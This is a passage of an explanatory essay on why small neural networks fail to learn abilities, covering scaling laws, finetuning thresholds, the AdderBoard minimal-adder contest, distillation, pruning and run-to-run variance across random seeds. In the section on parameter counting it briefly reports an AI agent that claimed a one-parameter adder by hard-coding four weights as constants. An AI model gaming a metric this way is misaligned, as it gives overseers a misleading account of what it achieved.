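A loss threshold only moves the question back a step, to why small models don't reach the required loss. For some of them the answer is too little data. Take Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and suppose an ability appears 0.5 above the irreducible loss. A model with 10 billion parameters gets there after about 100 billion tokens, and one with a billion parameters after about 2 trillion. A model with fewer than about 360 million parameters never gets there, so the loss threshold implies a minimum size after all. (The 2.2 that Du and colleagues observed can't go into this formula, because loss values depend on the text and on how it is split into tokens.)

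Poor training settings can also keep a small model's loss high. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters, using many random combinations of settings such as the learning rate. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random combinations at each of these sizes therefore has a 28 percent chance of finding at least one that good for the smaller model and a 73 percent chance for the larger one.

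Even a difference of 0.1 bits per character is large. At four characters per token, it is nearly 0.3 nats per token, close to the 0.33 that separated the models with 100 million and 10 billion parameters in the earlier scaling-law example. A badly tuned small model can therefore look much more limited than it is. But tuning doesn't remove the effect of size. Trying 256 combinations at each size produced an accurate scaling law in which the best-tuned small models still had a higher loss than the best-tuned large ones.

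The training method can also affect performance at a fixed size. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that 300-million-parameter models trained by distillation, which means imitating the predictions of other trained models, did better on three question-answering tests than all the other models of that size in the study. All of these models had only 200 million tokens of text, so the gain may be smaller when data is plentiful.

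### Finetuning moves the threshold

Finetuning is extra training on examples of a particular task. If a small model can do the task after finetuning, it was already large enough to hold a solution that ordinary training on general text had not produced. Snell and colleagues used finetuning to predict when abilities would appear in stronger models.

"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" tested versions of OpenLLaMA with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, saved at many points during training. Given only a few examples in the prompt, the weaker versions did no better than guessing on MMLU and a set of mathematical word problems. Finetuning raised the loss at which performance began to improve, so versions that had failed with prompting alone now succeeded. At the same loss, the shift was about the same for all three sizes, and it grew with the amount of finetuning data.

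This gives a way to forecast an ability before any model shows it:

1. Finetune weak models on different amounts of task data, down to a few hundred examples.
2. For each amount $D$, find the loss $E(D)$ at which performance starts to rise.
3. Fit the formula $E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$.
4. Set $D$ to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which the ability should appear without finetuning.

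Snell and colleagues predicted the threshold to within 0.1 nats on four tests, using only the 3-billion-parameter versions. For MMLU and the word problems, they could predict it from models trained with as little as a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. For CommonsenseQA and a grammar test, they needed models trained with about half that compute. They also predicted that models of the LLaMA 2 type would begin to solve a set of difficult programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, but they couldn't check this because the largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion.

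### A missing skill or a missing answer format

Snell and colleagues don't know whether finetuning teaches a model the skill or brings out one it already has. The second is plausible for MMLU. A few hundred examples can't teach a model the content of 57 subjects, but they can teach it to connect what it has already learned with the letter of an answer option. A model that couldn't do this would score at chance however much of the content it had learned.

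Snell and colleagues repeated the MMLU experiment with a method that changes each weight matrix only by adding the product of two vectors. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, this means choosing 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The threshold moved about as far as with full finetuning, which suggests that the model already had most of the necessary machinery before finetuning.

Better prompts, however, hardly moved the threshold. Snell and colleagues tried giving five examples instead of none, and training a set of artificial prompt tokens without changing the models' weights. If the models below the threshold had merely misunderstood what the question was asking for, the trained prompt should have helped them. It did help models that had already passed the threshold.

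Du and colleagues' results also count against the view that question format alone explains the threshold. Their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test whose multiple-choice format is similar to MMLU's. The researchers suspect that MMLU is harder because it requires broad knowledge, while RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer.

Still, small differences in test design can change the shape of a curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two sets of experiments that shared several training datasets and tests. On CommonsenseQA, scores in one set rose and fell as loss improved, but in the other they improved steadily. The sets differed in several ways, including model architecture, question format and the number of answer options, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. But a threshold on one version of a test is weak evidence that models below it lack the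 underlying skill.

### Which failures this view explains

Undertraining explains some of the low scores on MMLU, including Gopher's, which was below that of the smaller Chinchilla. The test's format may account for some of the others.

The strict metric explains much of the sudden rise in GPT-3's addition accuracy, but it doesn't explain why the small versions got so few digits right even though they were trained on plenty of text for their size. Better training settings might have helped them.

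Olsson and colleagues used a continuous quantity to measure how little one-layer transformers use context, so neither measurement nor short training explains that result. The view also doesn't explain why Huang and colleagues' narrow linear networks failed at rare tasks, because the measure gave credit for partial success and some runs were very long.

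## Can the small model hold the solution?

One working network is enough to show that a model of its size can hold the solution. Researchers have looked for such networks by setting weights by hand, training small models on the task alone, training them to imitate larger models, and cutting down large trained models. Ten-digit addition is the best-documented case, because dozens of people have competed to do it with as few parameters as possible.

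### A contest to shrink an adder

In early 2026, Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents each to train the smallest transformer that could add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99 percent accuracy. Claude Code's model had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644. He then opened a public contest, AdderBoard, with separate rankings for trained models and models with hand-set weights. Entries must solve at least 99 percent of 10,000 random test problems and write each answer one digit at a time. The code that runs them may not contain any addition logic.

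The records fell quickly. A forum comment by MarcLore (2026) gives the figures for the end of February.

| Time in 2026 | Smallest hand-set model | Smallest trained model |
|---|---|---|
| First entries | none | 1,644 |
| 28 February | 36 | 311 |
| March, MicroAdder's own report | | 57 |
| Mid-April, AdderBoard ranking | 10 | 62 |
| October, Ganesan's paper | 5 | |

The April ranking still listed an earlier, 67-parameter version of MicroAdder. In October, Ganesan (2026) wrote in *Infinity Machine* that the previous record for a hand-set model was 10 parameters under strict counting, or 6 under a disputed count. Ganesan also submitted a five-parameter design to the board.

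The trained model that led in April solved every test problem with a width of 3 and 62 parameters, so the minimum size is no larger than that. Several entrants had seen accuracy drop sharply below about 800 parameters, about 13 times as many, and the agent that built the 6,080-parameter model had reported a sudden transition at a width of 16. Either result could have been mistaken for a minimum size, especially the first, because several people found it independently.

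### What the contest counts as a parameter

AdderBoard counts a value once, however many times the network uses it. It counts learned position codes but not those that follow a fixed sine formula. A network can therefore contain many more numbers than its official size indicates.

The figure of 36 parameters depends heavily on the counting rule. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* reports 95 nonzero values in the weight matrices, or 36 without the identity matrices, which pass their input through unchanged. Reusing part of the digit embeddings would reduce the count to 28, and more liberal conventions would reduce it to about 12. *TinyAdder*, a nine-parameter design, stretches the rules by its author's own admission.

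A rival contest, described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, is stricter in one respect because it counts frozen parameters as well as trainable ones, along with most other numbers stored with the model. Values the network reuses in several places still count only once.

No rule entirely solves the problem, because a designer can build knowledge of the task into the architecture, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's argument about stored facts. Ganesan describes an AI agent that "reached" one parameter by rewriting four weights as constants in the program. The model did the same calculation, and stricter counting still gave five. The type of architecture also affects how many parameters are needed. In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, Liu guesses that a recurrent network, which carries a state from one step to the next, could add with fewer than ten parameters,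 since it needs little more than one unit for the current digit and one for the carry.

The records are therefore poor estimates of how much information addition requires, but they show that a one-layer transformer with a width of two or three can add ten-digit numbers without error.

### How five parameters add and carry

An AI agent worked out Ganesan's five-parameter design in a single eight-minute run. The design has one layer with two attention heads. It solved all 10,010 problems in each of three test sets, but none when its five parameters were given random values.

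The input lists the digits of each number from the ones place upward, with a zero after each number. The position code repeats every 11 tokens, so the two digits of a column and the answer digit for that column all have the same code. The network represents each digit as a number of steps around a dial with ten marks, where one step is 36 degrees. It finds the next answer digit as follows:

1. The first head averages the two digits in the current column. Doubling the average gives their sum, $a + b$.
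2. The second head looks at the previous column. It combines the sum $s$ of that column's digits with the answer digit $o$ that the network has just written, counting $o$ as negative. The result is $(s - o)/3$.
3. A gate compares this result with 1.5 and sets the carry $c$ to 1 if it is higher and to 0 if it is lower.
4. Each possible answer digit $k$ gets the score $\cos(36^\circ \times (a + b + c - k))$. The score is highest when $k$ is the last digit of $a + b + c$, because going past 9 on the dial leads back to 0.

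The second step works because the previous answer digit already includes any carry into its column. If that column didn't produce a carry, $o$ equals $s$ or $s + 1$, so $s - o$ is 0 or −1. If it did, $o$ is ten lower, so $s - o$ is 10 or 9. The threshold of 1.5 corresponds to $s - o = 4.5$, halfway between 0 and 9. In 195 + 208 = 403, $s - o$ is 10 for the units column, 9 for the tens and −1 for the hundreds.

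| Column | Digits | $s - o$ from the previous column | Carry | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 5 and 8 | 0 (no previous column) | 0 | 3 |
| Tens | 9 and 0 | 13 − 3 = 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 1 and 2 | 9 − 0 = 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Thousands | 0 and 0 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 | 0 |

The network never needs information from more than one column back, even when a carry passes through all ten. Its five parameters are the size of a step on the dial, the sharpness of attention, the sharpness of the gate, the gate's threshold and the factor that doubles the average.

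The 36-parameter design uses a different method. It multiplies each digit by its power of ten, adds the results into one running number, and reads off the digits of the answer from the left. It relies on precision instead of a step-by-step procedure, so it needs 64-bit arithmetic. Ordinary 32-bit numbers hold about seven decimal digits, too few for an eleven-digit sum. The author doubts that training could find this solution, because its very large output scores would probably make training unstable and hardly anyone trains at 64-bit precision.

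### What training finds

Hand-set weights prove that a solution fits but not that gradient descent can reach it. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) started from another entrant's trained 242-parameter model and reduced the design to 57 parameters in twelve steps. Each version learned all its parameters from random starting values and solved every test problem. The smallest trains in about five minutes on a single graphics processor. Zarechnev (as evindor) calls the report a weekend project and not a real scientific paper on the project's code page, but the code and the successful random seeds are public.

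MicroAdder has one layer and a width of five, with two dimensions for digits and three for positions. Its parameters divide up like this:

- 3 place the ten digits at equal distances along an arc of a circle.
- 6 give the positions of the equals sign and of the answer's leading digit.
- 13 determine which positions attend to which.
- 10 bring the result of attention back into the main stream of the network.
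- 10 feed the two hidden units that detect carries.
- 10 form a matrix that the network uses in three places, including the final choice of digit.
- 5 rescale the values between stages.

The interactive page *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* explains how the previous version detects a carry. The digits lie on the arc in order, so their height rises from digit 0 to digit 9. Attention averages the two digits in a column, and the height of the average indicates their sum. The two hidden units then detect whether the sum has reached 10.

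Ganesan's one-layer design passes carries along through its earlier answers. Zarechnev states that a one-layer model can't do this and has to work carries out from the input digits. But he also says, in the same report, that the 57-parameter version switched to carrying through its own answers when he forced it to reuse weights. Small changes in the architecture can evidently change the solution that training finds.

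Zarechnev's failed attempts show why unsuccessful training should be interpreted cautiously. At a width of six, the model reached 61.5 percent accuracy when three places shared one set of rescaling weights, and 0.08 percent when the attention output was simplified. Both changes worked at a width of five. Zarechnev also found that one hidden unit was not enough and concluded that carry detection requires two. But Ganesan's model detects carries with one gate, so any such requirement is specific to MicroAdder's design.

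Zarechnev calls the difference between hand-set and trained models the discoverability gap. He compared his 57-parameter trained model with a 40-parameter hand-set one, a ratio of 1.43, and concluded that the gap was closing. The hand-set record then dropped to 10 and later to Ganesan's 5, which raises the ratio to more than 11. But these ratios compare different architectures, so they don't measure how much extra capacity training needs in any one architecture. People can miss small solutions too, since 12 of the 21 hand-set entries in the April ranking were larger than the smallest trained one.

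### More carries in the training data

Such small models were hard to train partly because random examples rarely include the long carries that would correct a faulty carry procedure. In random pairs of ten-digit numbers, a carry that starts in the ones column and passes through all the others occurs about once in 2 billion problems.

Zarechnev had at first made 30 percent of the examples rich in carries and removed these whenever accuracy on single digits rose above 90 percent. Accuracy then fell, the examples came back, and the cycle repeated. In the new curriculum, 80 percent of early examples were rich in carries, and their share declined to zero on a fixed schedule. For the 57-parameter model, the share declined from step 15,000 to step 45,000, and the model suddenly began to get whole answers right at about step 44,000.

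According to Zarechnev, the new curriculum raised the success rate from about 10 percent of seeds to 100 percent. The old curriculum produced about one success in ten runs at 75 parameters, while the new one succeeded in all three runs at 74 parameters. If the curriculum made no difference, the chance that the four successes would include all three new runs is only about 1.4 percent, so the improvement is probably real. But three runs can't establish a rate of 100 percent, since a method that works half the time would succeed in all three runs one time in eight. For the 57-parameter model, Zarechnev reports one successful seed and no success rate.

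### A minimal network for the Game of Life

AdderBoard compares hand-set and trained models of different designs. An older study, *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (Springer and Kenyon, 2020), used the same design for both. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Springer and Kenyon trained small convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every cell, to predict the grid a given number of steps ahead.

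A very small network can hold the rule. Let $t$ be twice the number of live neighbors, plus 1 if the cell itself is alive. The cell is alive in the next step exactly when $t$ is 5, 6 or 7. One hidden unit can compute how far $t$ falls below 5, and another how far it rises above 7. Both are zero if the cell should be alive, and otherwise one of them is at least 1. A third unit subtracts both from 1 and replaces negative results with 0, which gives the cell's next state.

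The first two units each need nine weights and a bias, and the third needs two weights and a bias, for a total of 23 parameters. A final unit that turns the result into a prediction adds two more. Predicting $n$ steps takes $n$ copies of the 23-parameter part, so the whole network has $23n + 2$ parameters in $2n + 1$ layers.

Springer and Kenyon found that networks of this minimal size rarely learned the rule, and that learning it reliably took substantially more parameters. In networks close to the minimum, changing the sign of a single starting weight could decide whether training succeeded. The minimal network can represent the rule by construction, so the need for extra parameters comes from training. This is direct evidence that the size at which models start to learn a task can be larger than the smallest size that can hold the solution, though the networks in this study had nothing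 else to learn.

### Solutions from larger models

Setting weights by hand works only for tasks that people understand well enough to program. The person who wrote the 36-parameter adder by hand remarks that he couldn't do the same for a network that writes poetry. For tasks like writing poetry, the solution has to come from a larger trained model.

Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, is one way to test whether the small model can hold the solution. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained the same 32-billion-parameter model in two ways and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model scored 47.0 percent after reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers among its own attempts, and 72.6 percent after training on solutions from the much larger R1 model. It clearly had room for abilities that reinforcement learning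 had not produced, although a longer run might have produced more of them.

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that models with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently gain from training on long worked solutions or on solutions from stronger teachers. They often did better with shorter, simpler solutions. A failed distillation is therefore weak evidence that the student is too small, because a different teacher or style of solution may succeed.

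*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that distillation beats ordinary training when data or computation is scarce, but that ordinary training catches up when both methods have enough. It also found that a teacher can be too strong for its student and make it worse. Distillation therefore seems to help a small model reach its limit on average loss sooner, without changing that limit. This fits the scaling-law argument that a small model stays behind a larger one even with unlimited data. These results don't show whether a teacher can get a small model to learn a particular rare task by giving up other things.

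Pruning starts from a large model that has already learned the task. Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets show how far this can go in image classifiers. For language models, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, 2024) cut a 15-billion-parameter model to 8 and 4 billion, then retrained the smaller versions with the original as teacher. This took up to 40 times fewer training tokens than starting from scratch, and the pruned models scored up to 16 percent higher on MMLU. Models trained from scratch might catch up with enough data, so the result is better evidence that the method shortens training than that it gives small models a solution they can't otherwise learn.

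One AdderBoard entrant used a similar method on a very small model. He kept only the strongest components of the weight matrices in a trained 311-parameter adder, which left 275 parameters and an accuracy of 99.98 percent. The trained model had therefore used more capacity than its solution needed. Later entrants reached much smaller sizes by redesigning and retraining the network, so compressing one trained model doesn't reveal the minimum size either.

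### A small model that learned the rule first

Larger models are not always first to learn the more general solution. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers on a pattern-completion puzzle. The model sees three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, then two new tokens, and has to repeat whichever of the two completes the same pattern. After "cat dog dog, sun moon", the answer is "moon".

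Li and Webb compared a transformer with 85.9 million parameters in 12 layers and one with 0.53 million in two layers. Both learned from puzzles with a vocabulary of only 50 tokens. To test whether a model used an abstract representation of the pattern, they replaced the internal signal for ABA with the one for ABB, or the reverse, without changing the tokens. A model that relies on that signal should switch to the other pattern's answer.

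When the small model's accuracy first settled above 95 percent, it switched in 96.2 percent of cases. The large model switched in none at the corresponding point. Its solution worked on new puzzles but relied on token statistics, and the model adopted the abstract rule only after about 6.5 times as many steps as it had taken to solve the task. The small model showed no such statistical phase, but it took more steps than the large model to solve the task.

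Li and Webb suggest that the small model had too little capacity for the statistical solution and so went directly to the rule. If so, the minimum size applies to the statistical solution rather than the rule. They compare only two models, which differ in depth, width and number of heads, so the comparison doesn't establish which difference was responsible. It does show that 0.53 million parameters can hold the rule, and that a solution found in a large model doesn't necessarily need a large model. Li and Webb say it is unclear how such phases would unfold in large models trained on mixed data.

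### How small a circuit is inside a general model

All the adders and pattern solvers could use every weight for one task. To estimate how much of a broader model one task occupies, researchers have to isolate the circuit that performs it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made this easier in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping its performance on that task.

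In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The central part of the circuit is two neurons and one attention head. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and the other distinguishes double marks from single ones. At the end of the text, the head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal to copy its type.

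At a similar pretraining loss, circuits from the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits that the same pruning method extracted from ordinary dense models. The size of a circuit in an ordinary model is therefore a poor estimate of the size of the smallest subnetwork that could do the task. At a given model size, sparser models predicted text less well. The sizes of the sparse circuits are only upper bounds on the minimum, since a different training run or a better pruning method might produce smaller circuits.

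We also can't tell from a circuit's size how much room a small general model needs for it. The quotation circuit relies on representations of tokens and positions that the rest of the model also uses. Sharing can reduce the number of parameters that an additional task needs, but the task then has to use representations that suit the model's other tasks. AdderBoard's designers didn't face that constraint. They gave each digit its own token, chose the order of the digits, and could match the position code to the length of the problem. A model like GPT-3 has to recognize sums in ordinary text, where numbers have different lengths and people write the highest digit first.

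Even so, the smallest GPT-3 has about two million times as many parameters as MicroAdder, which supports the earlier estimate that addition on its own would fit. But success on an isolated task doesn't show whether other tasks used up the available capacity, as they did in the linear networks of Huang and colleagues.

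## Do all training runs of one size end the same way?

The tiny adders show that a solution can fit in a network far smaller than those that usually learn it, but how often training finds it is a separate question. If small models fail only because the solution doesn't fit, every run below the minimum size should fail, whereas if training has trouble finding a solution that does fit, a run should occasionally succeed. It takes many runs at each size to tell which explanation is right, and most studies of scale have only one.

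### Hundreds of runs of the same adder

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on addition with hundreds of random seeds. The numbers had up to 35 digits in training and 40 in the test. The models wrote each answer from the ones digit upward, and hints in the problems marked which digits to add together. Earlier work had found that with these two aids, transformers can add numbers 10 to 15 digits longer than any they trained on.

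One series of models had six layers and between 1 and 12 attention heads per layer. The other had eight heads per layer and between 1 and 12 layers. Each head had 64 dimensions, so adding heads made the model wider.

At many sizes the outcomes were bimodal, with one cluster of runs adding the longer numbers well and another adding them badly. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it got at least 20 percent of the 40-digit problems completely right. As models grew, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result jumped at one size. For example, if successful runs score 90 percent and failed ones score 0, increasing the share of successes from 40 to 60 percent raises the average score from 36 to 54 percent, but the most common score from 0 to 90 percent.

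Zhao and colleagues trained all their models until they converged on numbers of the training lengths, so the failed runs were not stuck with a high training loss. Those runs had learned a method that doesn't extend to longer numbers, and using such a method doesn't raise the loss on the training data.

The same is true of a grammar task in which they also found bimodal outcomes. The model turns statements into questions. It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front, and both rules fit every training example. They give different results for "The dog that can't swim can run", which the first rule turns into "Can't the dog that swim can run?" A model that learned this wrong rule fails on nearly all such sentences, though it still gets nearly all ordinary ones right.

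Bimodal outcomes are probably more likely on tasks like these than on tasks where failure raises the training loss. Zhao and colleagues note that differences between seeds may be harmless when the test resembles the training data.

### Clusters under a continuous measure

The strict metric could have created these clusters by itself. If errors on the 40 digits were independent, a model that got 90 percent of the digits right would get 1.5 percent of answers right, and one that got 98 percent of the digits right would get 45 percent.

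To check for this, Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by its worst token:

$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \max_i L_i(x)$

Here $X$ is the set of test problems and $L_i(x)$ is the model's loss on token $i$ given the correct tokens before it. The measure changes smoothly with the model's predictions, but the runs still formed two clusters, most visibly at sizes where successes and failures were about equally common. So the metric argument doesn't explain the split, although averaging over digits instead of taking the worst one might bring the clusters closer together.

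### Where the first successes appear

At the smallest sizes, no run could add the longer numbers. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers in models with eight heads per layer, and at two heads per layer in models with six layers. The change was abrupt, since these first successes already performed far better than the failures. Zhao and colleagues propose that this point marks the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs at these sizes still failed, and the typical run succeeded only in larger models.

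The two floors are far apart in parameters, so a floor in this task depends on the model's shape as well as its size. A standard transformer layer of width $d$ has about $12d^2$ weights. By that estimate, the model with six layers and two heads has about 1.2 million weights, and the model with two layers and eight heads has about 6.3 million. The smaller model could learn to add longer numbers, while the larger one produced no highly successful runs.

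Zhao and colleagues found another limit tied to depth in a counting task, where the model writes out consecutive numbers. They trained models on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. One-layer models were nearly perfect at length 30 but failed at length 60 with every seed and width tried.

These results don't prove that the smaller models have no room for the solution. If each run has a 1.5 percent chance of success, all the runs in a set of 200 will fail about one time in 20. Ganesan's hand-set adder also has only one layer, though it handles numbers of a fixed length and its position code lines up the columns. A model that relies on hints has to find the digit next to a matching label. This resembles what an induction head does and may need more layers for the same reason.

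Still, the abruptness is some evidence for a limit on what the models can represent. If smaller models could represent the solution but were less likely to learn it, we would expect successes to become gradually rarer as models shrink, and hundreds of runs should include a few successes at two layers.

### What one run per size would show

A researcher who trains one model at each size will usually see the first success at a size well above the floor. The table uses made-up success rates for six sizes, with the true floor at size 2.

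| Size | Chance that a run succeeds | Chance that the first success occurs at this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 20% | 19% |
| 4 | 50% | 38% |
| 5 | 80% | 30% |
| 6 | 95% | 7% |

The researcher would correctly identify the minimum size one time in 20. About three times in four, the first success would come at size 4 or above, so the smaller sizes would look incapable of the task. In 27 percent of such experiments, a larger model would fail after a smaller one had succeeded.

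The shape of a curve plotting results against model size also depends partly on luck. In the counting task, Zhao and colleagues drew one curve per seed, connecting its results at each size. One curve jumped suddenly and another rose almost in a straight line, even though the data and training settings were the same. Using the same seed at two sizes doesn't make the runs comparable, because the two networks' starting weights have no meaningful relation. Each curve therefore connects separate random runs, and it jumps when a run fails at one size and the run at the next size succeeds.

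Averages over many runs can also mislead. On the counting task, average accuracy fell as models grew over part of the size range. The average among successful runs did not fall, so the decline came from runs being less likely to succeed. In its summary for non-specialists, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* concludes that testing a single model can't show what models of that size are capable of.

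### Relearning a multiple-choice test

Training hundreds of full-size language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues used a cheaper approximation. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones in two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They then trained each whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 reinitialisations for each mixture in the main experiments.

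When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models got almost no test questions right. At 10 percent, they split into two clusters, one scoring near zero and the other at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. When MMLU made up more than 20 percent, all 80 scored around or above the guessing level. The 1.5-billion-parameter models already did so when MMLU made up 10 percent of the mixture.

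The clusters also appeared in the loss on the correct answers. For the 10 percent mixture, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the distribution has a single peak ($p < 0.001$).

The smaller model was large enough to have the ability, since it scored 39.5 percent on MMLU before the researchers randomised its top layers. The models that scored near zero failed because they didn't produce valid answer options, so the split is mostly between models that follow the answer format and models that don't. The comparison between sizes is less reliable, because the larger models went through their training data five times and the smaller ones twice.

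It is also unclear how sharply the larger model's runs divide. The 2025 version of the paper described a gradual transition as the share of MMLU questions rose from 0.01 to 0.5 percent. The 2026 revision reports two clusters for this model too, based on 20 seeds per mixture.

Reinitialising the top layers is only an approximation of independent training, because all 80 runs began with the same lower layers, already trained on a huge amount of text. Runs that started from scratch could develop different features in those layers, and their outcomes might vary more or cluster differently. The experiment also tests how a model relearns an ability it once had. Zhao and colleagues hope others will check whether the clusters appear when models train from scratch.

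### Ten seeds of Pythia

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) makes part of that check possible for small language models. It adds nine training runs to the original Pythia run at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), for a total of ten seeds per size. Each run lasted 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens.

Benchmark accuracy was mostly similar across seeds. The only exceptions were two runs at 410 million parameters, both of which had loss spikes during training. But models with similar scores often chose different answers to individual questions. Agreement between pairs of runs ended at about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Runs with similar average scores can therefore differ in particular abilities.

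*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these 50 runs to test abilities one at a time. In the paper's main task, the model is given a string of numbers followed by most of the same string again, and has to predict the last number. The task counted as solved if the correct number was the model's most likely prediction at the end of training.

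All ten runs solved the task at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Below 160 million, some runs solved it and others never did. The successful runs learned it at widely different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Three other tasks showed the same trend: repeating a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

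The main test used a single prompt, so it exaggerates how reliable the larger models were. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several prompts of the same kind, only seven of the ten runs at 410 million parameters solved all of them. Ten runs is also a small sample. If each run at a given size had only a 74 percent chance of succeeding, all ten would still succeed about one time in 20.

A run that "never" solves the task might have solved it with more training. Suppose runs learn the task at random, at a constant rate, and the average wait equals the length of training. Then 37 percent of runs would still lack the ability at the end, but only 14 percent would if training lasted twice as long. On this reading, larger models succeed more often because they learn the task sooner on average.

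Longer training might not have worked that way. Van der Wal and colleagues found that average benchmark accuracy dropped between about step 10,000 and step 100,000 at every size except 410 million parameters, and the smallest models dropped the most. They connect this with earlier findings that small language models can get worse late in training because their internal representations have too few dimensions for the output layer.

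### Attention patterns from a later checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues also examined what changes when a run acquires an ability. The model's probability for the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. They compared the two checkpoints as follows:

1. Give the later model the prompt and record each head's attention pattern, meaning how much weight each position gives to every earlier one.
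2. Give the earlier model the same prompt, but replace one head's attention pattern with the recorded one. Everything else in the earlier model stays the same, including the information that the head copies from each position.
3. Measure how much the probability of the correct token rises, and repeat this for every head.
4. Replace the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effect together.

The last step raised the earlier model's probability almost to the later model's level, and no single head was responsible for the increase. In the number task, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to copy, the same two roles that Olsson and colleagues described for induction heads.

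The earlier model could evidently do most of the task once it attended to the right places. But it was only 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, from learning the task unaided. Baherwani and colleagues did not insert patterns into small models that still failed at the end of training, which would test more directly whether those models lacked only the attention pattern. The checkpoints are also so far apart that an improvement spread over a billion tokens would look abrupt.

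### Why more heads help

No one knows the correct attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues built two tasks for which they knew it. In the first, called a linear map, the model receives 16 random bits and has to output 16 new ones. Each new bit is 1 if an odd number of its three assigned input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The model therefore has to solve 16 sparse parity problems at once, and the correct pattern for each new bit is to attend to its three assigned bits.

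The loss of a one-layer model stayed flat for long periods and then dropped, each time because the model had learned one more output bit. In the drop examined, two heads changed from nearly uniform attention to the correct pattern for that bit. Runs with different seeds learned the bits in different orders.

The second task uses a row of coloured cells that changes repeatedly. One of 256 rules determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The model has to work out which rule applies from the earlier rows. Longer rows don't change the rules, but they make the three relevant cells harder to find. With 512 cells per row, the sequence has 8,192 tokens, and no model made progress within 10,000 training steps.

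More heads lowered the final loss in both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately for the right pattern, much as each neuron does in Edelman and colleagues' account of sparse parity. Baherwani's group then kept the model's width at 128 and divided it among different numbers of heads. For the linear map, 128 heads of one dimension each worked well. For the coloured cells, one-dimensional heads made learning much slower and left a slightly higher loss, probably because each head needs enough dimensions to hold information about the rule. Heads in the coloured-cell task therefore had a minimum useful size, above which their number mattered more than their size.

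The researchers gave the model the correct attention pattern by adding a bonus to the attention scores of the relevant positions. This removed the long flat period in both tasks. On a harder linear map, where each output depends on 8 of the 16 inputs, a model that made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus learned the task in under 1,000 with it. In the coloured-cell task, the flat period shrank to about 100 steps, regardless of the row's length.

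The unaided models were the same size, which makes their failure look like a problem of search. But the bonus supplies part of the solution from outside, so it doesn't prove that the model's own weights could have produced the required pattern, especially for the harder linear maps. Setting those weights by hand to produce the pattern would settle the question.

Extra depth had mixed effects. Models with 8 or 12 layers did not learn the linear map within 10,000 steps, although one layer was enough. For the coloured cells, one layer was too few when there were many rules, and adding layers helped. An MLP-Mixer, which combines positions using fixed learned weights instead of attention, learned the linear map about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the coloured cells.

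### A low floor and a wide range above it

The results fit a real but low minimum size. Across a wide range of sizes above it, larger models usually had a better chance of learning the task and, in Pythia, learned it sooner. Two runs of the same size can end differently, which a size limit alone can't explain. But successes also disappear suddenly at the bottom of the range, which is hard to explain as purely a search problem.

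Zhao and colleagues suggest that abilities compete for capacity in small language models, and that the seed influences which ones a model learns. If so, crowding out could still explain why some runs of one size succeed and others fail. But a single success shows that a model of that size can learn the task from that data mixture, which, according to the strict view, is impossible below the minimum size.

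The gap between the floor and the observed threshold also depends on the training setup. More training steps or a better data mixture would raise the success rate at a given size, so the typical run would start to succeed at a smaller size. No one has measured this gap for a complex ability in a general language model.

### Models above a billion parameters

The main gap in the evidence is for models with over 1 billion parameters, trained from scratch with many seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of the cost. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

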